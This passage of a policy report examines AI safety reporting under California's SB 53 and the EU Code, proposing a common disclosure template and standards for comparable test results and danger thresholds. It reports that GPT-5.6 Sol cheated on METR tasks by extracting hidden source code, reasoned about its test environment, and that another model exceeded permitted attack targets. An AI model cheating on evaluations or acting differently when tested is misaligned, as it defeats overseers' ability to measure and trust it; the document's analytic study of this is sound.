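To cover safety mitigations, a company would describe how it monitors the models and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring. Outsiders could then look for weaknesses the company missed. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

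The governance category covers which uses are prohibited, which employees have access, and how the company responds to worrying behavior. These disclosures matter because a powerful unreleased model gives power to the few people who can use it. They would help outsiders judge whether an insider could misuse the model unnoticed.

If companies can't provide everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviors a company watches for and its planned responses, the differences between internal and public models, the safeguards on internal models, and the share of changes to the training process that experts review.

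Two companies could calculate the last item differently, even though it is a number and so looks the easiest to compare. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its training software. Experts review the 900 small changes, which are 10 lines each, but not the 100 large ones, which are 500 lines each. The company has reviewed 90 percent of the changes but only 9,000 of 59,000 lines, or about 15 percent. A common report would have to specify which figure companies should give.

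Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in each system card, because a company might otherwise never mention research that didn't contribute to a released model. SB 53 has a similar default of every three months, but it also allows "another reasonable schedule", which makes reports harder to compare. If one company reports on January to March and another on January to June, officials can't isolate the first quarter for both.

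The larger difference is who can read the reports. Charnock and colleagues would publish a general account and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. SB 53 makes the whole summary of internal use confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention these summaries. The Office's annual report covers only incidents. Legislators could therefore end up revising the law without even combined figures on internal use.

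A list of questions wouldn't ensure truthful answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can rarely confirm a report on internal use without access to the models and the systems around them. They still think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since they also expect companies to be reluctant to reveal weak safeguards or poor oversight.

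### Who should see what

Companies often object that detailed reports help attackers and competitors, and for some details they are right. The exact settings of a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would help someone get around it, and a description of a new training technique could save a rival months of work. But an attacker gains nothing from knowing how many days an outside evaluator spent with the model.

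Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods that shape a model's general behavior from safeguards that catch particular violations. A company can usually describe the methods without exposing a weakness, but details of the safeguards may need protection. For most sensitive details, restricting who can read them is better than leaving them out of the report.

The public needs the basic conclusions and enough detail about how the company reached them to compare companies. That includes whether a model crossed a danger threshold, which version the company tested and who else tested it. The regulator should have the full report, because it can't otherwise judge whether the public version is fair. Vetted outside experts, bound by confidentiality, need the technical evidence, such as test records and safeguard settings, because a small state agency may lack the skills to check it.

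California could adapt existing rules to choose those experts. Its new registration law for AI auditors, Mondaq explains, bars them from taking on work where a financial or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and from evaluating their own earlier work. The law covers who may conduct audits, but the same tests would suit people who read confidential reports. The registration requirement doesn't begin until 2029, although the governor has ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward.

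If developers report everything to the government and nothing to the public, the public can't compare them. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by early August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or confirm who had taken part. The public therefore couldn't tell whether any company had met a standard, or whether two companies had met the same one.

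SB 53 lets companies redact their public documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, protecting public safety or complying with another law. They must explain their redactions where they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

The redaction rules have two weaknesses. First, the developer must keep the full text but doesn't have to file it with the state, so officials wouldn't normally see what was redacted. Second, the rules apply only to what a developer removes from a document. A large developer has to provide only a summary, so it can leave an awkward detail out of the first draft and, on a plain reading, have no redaction to explain. A report with fixed questions would make this harder because readers would notice a missing answer.

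The European system gives the regulator much more. A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for release. Every company must also keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

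The European public is entitled to less information. A company must publish a summarized report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. So although European officials can compare companies in more depth than Californian officials can, the public in Europe might see less than the public in California does.

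California could adopt the European approach with little extra work for companies that have signed the Code, since they already prepare an unredacted report for the AI Office. The state would need a secure way to receive the report and an exemption from public records requests, both of which SB 53 already provides for internal-use summaries.

### A template of common fields

A common template would have a few fixed questions, and developers could add anything else. The template below has ten fields for a large developer's model report. Smaller developers might have to complete only some of them. "Experts" means vetted outside experts with a duty of confidentiality.

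| Field | Exact question | Form of answer | Who sees it | Evidence for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Versions | Which versions does this report cover, and when did staff and the public first get access to each? | List with dates | Public | Version names in the product; access records |
| 2. Training | How many operations did you use to train the model, including later modifications? | Range and exact number | Range: public. Number: regulator | Data center capacity; training records |
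| 3. Hazards | Did you assess the model for each hazard listed in the law? | Yes or no for each, with a reason for every "no" | Public | Dated assessment files |
| 4. Thresholds | Did the model reach any capability threshold in your framework? | "Yes", "no" or "could not rule it out" for each | Public | Published framework; test records |
| 5. Version tested | Did you test the exact version you released? Did you also test it with safeguards off? When did testing end? | Two yes-or-no answers and a date | Public | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released files; test records |
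| 6. Safeguards | Which safeguards address each hazard, and how many hours did testers spend trying to defeat them? | List of types and a number | Types and hours: public. Settings and results: regulator and experts | Testers' reports; repeat attempts on the released model |
| 7. Outside evaluators | Who tested the model before release, for how many working days, and could they publish without your approval? | Names, number, yes or no | Public | Signed statement from each evaluator; contracts |
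| 8. Decision to release | Why did you judge the remaining risk acceptable, and which findings would change your judgment? | Text of up to 500 words and a list | Redacted text: public. Full text: regulator | Dated record of the decision; later tests and incidents |
| 9. Internal use | Which privileged tasks did the model do in the 90 days before release, and what share of the lines it changed in training code did a human expert review? | Checklist and percentage | Checklist: public. Percentage: regulator and experts | Access and code-review records |
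| 10. Omissions | What did you remove from the public version, and what important information about risk does this form not cover? | Number of removals on each legal ground; text | Public. Removed text: regulator | Full report held by the regulator |

The range in field 2 has a precedent in California's law on training data, which lets developers report the size of their datasets in general ranges. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The last column addresses this complaint. Listing the evidence doesn't verify anything by itself, but it shows developers which records to keep and inspectors which to request.

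Take two fictional companies that both report that outside experts tested their model before release and that it remained below every threshold. Their answers to fields 5 and 7 could look like this:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the exact version released | Yes | No |
| Also tested with safeguards off | Yes | No |
| Testing ended | 9 days before release | 60 days before release |
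| Outside evaluators' time | 20 working days | 3 working days |
| Evaluators could publish without approval | Yes | No |

The reader can see that Company A has much better evidence for its claim, even if the two companies used entirely different tests, but can't conclude from this that Company B's model is more dangerous. Comparing the test scores would require further rules on how companies run and report their tests.

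Critics of fixed forms worry that a company's lawyers will write one safe answer and reuse it for every model. That would certainly happen with a field such as "Describe your commitment to safety", but it's less likely when the answer must be a date, a number or a choice about a particular model. Field 6 requires the number of hours spent testing because a tester who attacked a safeguard for ten minutes could truthfully answer "yes" to a question about whether testing took place.

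Companies can still answer field 8 with boilerplate, since no form can force them to explain their reasoning well. The regulator can at least compare each answer with the company's previous one. If the new model is much more capable but the explanation is word for word the same, the regulator should ask why.

A form can also lead companies that used to disclose more to cut back to the minimum. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their proposal and respond that companies shouldn't treat the proposed list as complete. That probably won't persuade a company that wants to do as little as possible. SB 53's encouragement to match industry best practices has the same weakness.

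Field 10 deals with part of the problem by requiring companies to report important information that the other fields miss. If several companies report the same kind of information there, the regulator could give it its own field in the next edition. Some companies would still cut back, but readers could rely on a minimum, which they can't do when each company decides how much a summary should contain.

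The form would need regular revision. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the three state laws, shares the view behind SB 53 that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The speed of change is a good reason not to name particular tests in a statute, since a test that distinguishes between models today may be too easy next year, but it is a much weaker reason not to ask which version of a model a company tested. The template would therefore fit best in a regulation or official guidance that an agency can update each year, with the core questions kept the same so that readers can follow a company over time.

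In California, this would probably take new legislation, because SB 53's provisions on model reports don't authorize any agency to prescribe a form. The state's November recommendations could be a starting point. According to CalMatters, they call for state standards on safety, security and transparency that refer to national and international ones. New York may be able to act sooner, since its regulator can already make rules under the state's law.

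## Reporting test results in a form that can be compared

Two companies could test the same model for the same danger and get very different scores because they gave it different tasks, tools or numbers of attempts, or defined success differently. A reader who saw only the scores would probably conclude that one company's model was more dangerous.

### Tasks, versions and safeguards

The format of a test's questions can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares OpenAI's o1 and o3 models on two formats of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. When the models had to choose one correct answer from a list, both scored 59 percent. When they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI's report on o3 used the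 easier format, with a slightly different set of questions, so its readers saw no progress between the two models.

Readers also need a human baseline, the score of people who take the same test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its ChemBio results only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

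The model version matters because developers often test an earlier checkpoint than the one they release. Safeguards matter because a test with them on measures what an ordinary user could get from the model, while a test with them off is closer to what someone who had defeated them could get. But turning safeguards off doesn't always raise the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two ChemBio tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed the safeguards also damaged its abilities.

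When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it compared how often two models went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in 0 percent. OpenAI's sentence reporting these results gives the safeguard setting only for Sol. If Astra had its safeguards on, the comparison would combine the effect of a better model with the effect of the safeguards.

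### The software around the model

A test harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory during a test and records its answers. It is one part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation also includes prompts, extra training and repeated attempts.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, show how much a harness can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous ability, but the same problem would arise in a test that did. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

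These two scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Astra got the first score at maximum effort and the second at high effort. The results at matching settings separate the two effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
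| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness adds between about 36 and 81 points in this table, so a reader couldn't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every Standard score.

Many press reports missed the difference between the harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 percent was widely reported alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Those scores are about 92 points apart, but the gap is about 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

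OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its own products use.

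ARC Prize responds that one harness measures how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Safety reports need both results. A common harness makes companies easier to compare, although it can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on stored reasoning. A malicious user would choose whatever setup worked best, so the result with the strongest harness is a closer measure of the actual danger.

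ARC-AGI-3 also has two different human baselines. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. However, the score depends on how few actions a player takes, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public set. A company could therefore describe Sol's 38.3 percent as far below human performance or fairly close to it.

### How testers score cheating

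METR (2026) tried to estimate the "50 percent time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

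| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding loopholes, which the test wasn't meant to measure. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and it relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to judge that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models.

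The scoring rule also changes how Sol compares with its rivals. According to Transformer, Sol's 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A figure of over 270 hours would be more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6, though a fair comparison would have to rescore any cheating by Opus 4.6 in the same way.

A company that reports such a test should give the number of cheating attempts and the result under all three rules. It should also publish the instructions it gave the model, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

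### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. The probability that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 20 percent success rate and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 attempts | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
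|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |

One company could report 20 percent and another 89 percent for the same model, and both would be right. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can easily make repeated attempts and tell when one has worked, as with breaking into a computer. The lower figure is more relevant when the attacker can't recognize a correct answer, as when choosing among ten laboratory protocols that all look plausible.

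Readers can't use the formula to convert a model's average single-attempt score on a whole test into its score after several attempts. A model that has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt will solve about 89 of them at least once in ten attempts. A model that always solves 20 of the tasks and never solves the other 80 will still solve only 20. Both models average 20 percent on a single attempt, so companies need to report results for each task, or at least both the single-attempt score and the score after a stated number of attempts.

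### Small samples

Long tests are expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10.

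The newer checkpoint looks twice as good, but ten attempts are too few to show this. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

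For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is about 11 to 60 percent, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31 to 83 percent. The intervals overlap a lot. That alone doesn't rule out a difference, but a direct calculation also gives little evidence of one. If both checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time.

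If one model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and another in 60 of 100, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 22 to 40 percent and 50 to 69 percent, so the difference between the models would be clear. But AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 100 attempts could use ten billion tokens per model.

Counting completed steps gets more information from each attempt. The first Mythos checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished the attack. A second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", provides further evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI had not seen any model complete it before.

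### What a comparison requires

To compare two companies' results on a network attack like this one, a reader would need at least the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Name and version of the test, number of steps, and whether anyone defends the network |
| Model | Exact checkpoint tested and how it differs from the released one |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and how many attempts ended in a refusal |
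| Harness and elicitation | Tools, memory, prompts, reasoning effort and any extra training |
| Budget | Maximum tokens and time per attempt |
| Attempts | Number started, number excluded and why, and whether the score is for one attempt or the best of several |
| Scoring | What counts as success, credit for partial progress, and treatment of cheating |
| Result | Raw counts, average progress and a 95% interval |
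| Human baseline | Who took the test, with what time and tools, or who estimated how long it would take |

The table should record whether a test network had active defenders, because an attack is much easier without them. AISI warns that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Mythos's success doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended system.

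If two companies' tests match on everything except the model, a reader can compare the scores directly. If the tests differ in one respect, such as the harness, one of the companies could run its model both ways and publish both results. This would at least show how much the difference matters for that model.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard to make ChemBio test reports more informative. The three lead authors independently expanded an earlier checklist, drawing on gaps they had seen in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to grade two model reports, so that the authors could find and clarify wording that graders interpreted differently.

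STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it includes a specified minimum and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further details. Otherwise it gets nothing.

| Category | Criteria | What it covers | Example of the minimum | Addition for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, which scores would be worrying, and a sample question | One question and answer | Whether they are typical of the test |
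| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, source of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers | Which AI model graded the answers | How the testers had modified it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Versions, safeguards and methods of bringing out ability | List of methods | Detailed methods, including limits on time or tokens |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty and results under other conditions | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs |
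| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison | Number of people and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, likely progress, time for review and disagreements | A general statement of the time for review | A rough number of days |

Some criteria apply only to certain tests. For example, the criteria on human graders don't apply to multiple-choice tests. A company may withhold sensitive details and still get credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that vouches for them in the report.

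Otherwise, only information in the model report counts. If a test's original paper gives human scores, the company must repeat them in its report. This saves readers from finding a separate paper for every test, though it seems a little pedantic.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion. They give half points for partial efforts, but adding the points into a total would be misleading. Two reports could have the same total if one lost a point for leaving out the model version and the other for not describing how the company recruited graders, although the first omission does much more harm to a comparison between companies.

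STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the company describes it well enough for readers to spot the flaws. Two reports with perfect grades can also use completely different tests. STREAM therefore helps readers judge whether a comparison is fair but doesn't put the scores on one scale.

The first version of the standard covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a difficult task. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend the standard to tests of cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. That seems right for most of the criteria, but reports on cyber tests would also need details about network defenses and cheating.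 For tests of whether a model might escape human control, a report should include how often the model appeared to realize it was being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and a model that does this may behave differently when it thinks it isn't being tested.

### How three model reports did

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports between April and June of that year, before STREAM existed. Two researchers graded most of the tests independently, then all three discussed the grades and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one researcher did the initial grading for Gemini. The researchers also sent their grades to the companies and considered any objections.

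Of the 23 criteria in the tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any report. The results for individual tests were weaker. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions on biological risk. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's.

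The companies often left out different things, so they could fix many of the gaps by copying one another's reporting. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. OpenAI also explained clearly how it had changed the protocol test from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

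The seven unmet criteria may be harder to satisfy. No report gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or complicated planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed, which would reveal little to an attacker and wouldn't spoil the rest of the test.

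The study has some important limits. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading reports against their own idea of good practice. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse. Because the reports predate SB 53, the results don't show whether a legal duty has improved reporting. Reed and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise on later models.

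### Reports by outside evaluators

Whether an outside evaluator's test result is more trustworthy than the developer's own depends on who the evaluators are, what access they had and whether the developer could stop them from publishing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of such details, which evaluators could publish separately or as part of a model report. Evaluators would report six kinds of information, justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limits of their work.

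Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organizations. They scored each report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

| Information | What to report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope and purpose of the test, and when the result will be out of date | 1.25 |
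| How | Procedure and meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | Access to the model, time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid, and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks, and how to submit corrections | 1.10 |

The two lowest scores are for the information readers most need to judge an evaluator's independence and thoroughness. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access or resources. Three gave some details about how the evaluators were selected or any conflicts of interest, but mostly about the people who provided human baselines. None stated when its results would be out of date. Scores also varied within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

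METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of better disclosure. METR lists the model versions it could use and explains that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

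If one company can block unfavorable findings and another can't, the first company's published evaluations may look better even if its models are no safer.

Audit cards have some of the same limits as STREAM. An evaluator could get full marks by admitting that nobody had reviewed its work and explaining why. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra reporting could burden small organizations and that readers would still struggle to verify what evaluators disclosed.

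### Common tests or common descriptions

A regulator could require every company to run the same tests, which would let readers compare scores directly. It could instead let companies choose their own tests and require them to describe the results in a standard way. A reader might then know exactly how two companies got scores of 40 and 60 percent on different virology tests but still be unable to tell which model knew more virology.

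The biggest problem with common tests is saturation, when models do so well that a test no longer separates them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported ARC-AGI-3 scores of 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Astra had reached 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and was close to the maximum score with the other harness. A law that named this test in July would have been out of date within months.

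AISI has kept one set of cyber tests useful by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit makes results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it also understates what the models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. A company that chooses its own tests can replace one as soon as it gets too easy, but each replacement makes the company's progress harder to follow.

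Shared tests also encourage companies to train for them. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but a low score is more convenient on a test of dangerous abilities. A company that knew the questions could train its model to refuse or fail those questions while leaving similar abilities intact. Letting companies choose their own tests creates a similar problem, because they can pick tests that their models are likely to fail.

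Keeping the questions secret would make this kind of training harder and avoid publishing dangerous information, but outsiders would struggle to judge whether the questions measured the right thing. Keeping them secret from the company being tested is also difficult, because evaluators normally send them to a model running on the company's computers. A contract could prohibit the company from storing the questions or training on them, but evaluators might not be able to detect a violation.

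The best solution would probably be a small set of common tests alongside each company's own. An independent body would write the common tests, publish a few sample questions and run the rest on every covered model, first with the same harness and budget, then with each developer's strongest setup. Companies would describe their other tests using STREAM or something similar.

The independent body would need to replace some questions every year and run the old and new versions of the test on the same several models. For example, if those models scored about 90 percent on the old version and 50 percent on the new one, readers would know that a score of 60 percent on the new version wasn't a sign of decline.

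Such a body would need money, expert staff and cooperation from the companies, so it would take time to set up. Regulators could require standard descriptions much sooner because companies already have most of the information. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard, they needed only a few sentences for many of the criteria.

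## Comparing developers' own danger thresholds and tracking changes to them

Developers compare their test results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework binding but lets the developer set the thresholds in it. If Company A's model reached its threshold and Company B's didn't, Company B might have a less dangerous model or just a higher threshold.

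### Ten subjects and no required level

SB 53 lets the developer decide what probably matters most for safety in each of the ten subjects in AGORA's text of the law.

| Subject | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards and industry best practices | Which ones to use |
| 2. Capability thresholds | How dangerous a model must be to reach them |
| 3. Mitigations | How strong they must be |
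| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Which findings would stop the release |
| 5. Outside assessors | How much to use them, if at all |
| 6. Updates to the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | How big a change counts |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | How to find and respond to them |
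| 9. Internal governance | Who has the final say |
| 10. Risks from internal use | How much risk to accept |

On a plain reading, a developer could set its biological threshold at the ability to design and build a pandemic virus with no human help, then describe in detail how it would test for that ability. The framework would cover the subject, but the developer might release several dangerous models before it had to add extra safeguards.

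The EU's Code of Practice puts some limits on how companies set their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published frameworks of twelve companies, quotes the rule that a company must define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The company must therefore always describe a more dangerous model than the one it is releasing, but it decides how much more dangerous that model is.

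Some companies now have two frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document's contents page lists risk tiers for cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework instead tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic likewise has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anyone comparing companies needs to check that they have the same kind of document from each.

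### Thresholds for two hazards

The table below compares four developers' thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has the least detailed framework of the four. The wording is from 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. OpenAI's and G42's versions were still their latest in September 2026, according to a collection of frameworks in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its maker doesn't know about.

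| Developer and version | Biological weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | **High:** gives a "novice" with basic relevant training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create a known threat. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment | **High:** significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm (the general definition). **Critical:** develops working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
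| Anthropic, version 2.2 | **CBRN-3:** can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. **CBRN-4:** substantially helps a moderately resourced state program | No fixed level, but on a list of capabilities to investigate |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | **CBRN uplift level 1:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | **Cyber uplift level 1:** for models that help people carry out attacks |
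| G42, February 2025 | Helps someone with "only introductory biology experience" develop a weapon, or helps design a much more damaging new one | "Could facilitate cybersecurity threats" |

The companies also differ in how they decide that a model has reached a level and in what they promise to do when it has. Most of this information comes from the Future of Life Institute, which compared developers' frameworks with the EU Code.

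| Developer | Evidence and decision | Promised safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated tests, then expert tests if needed; an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results | High: protections before release and security during development. Critical: protections during development too |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Full assessment after a large rise in computing or six months of further improvements; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | For models under its "ASL-3" standard: monitoring, attempts to break the safeguards, and security against specified types of attacker |
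| Google DeepMind | Regular tests with a lower "alert threshold" that gives early warning | Review of a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| G42 | Tests at set times that try to bring out the model's full ability | "Strict, proactive measures" |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CBRN-3 are the closest match. Both concern someone with basic technical training, but Anthropic's wording includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating the threat. A model that helped a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it might reach OpenAI's level without reaching Anthropic's.

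Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Under its 2025 framework, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. If a new model gave a novice the same dangerous help that a rival's free model already provides, it could meet OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's threshold but probably not Meta's. Meta's test would also get harder to meet as other companies' models improved.

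Even identical labels can mislead readers, because developers define them differently. A model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to produce a known weapon could be rated High by OpenAI but Critical under Microsoft's 2025 framework.

The promised safeguards are even harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic described its safeguards as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols, and that OpenAI gave only illustrative examples. xAI's safeguards didn't correspond to its thresholds at all. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI generally doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Two companies that promise "strong protections" at the same level of danger could therefore mean very different things.

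### Comparing findings from September 2026

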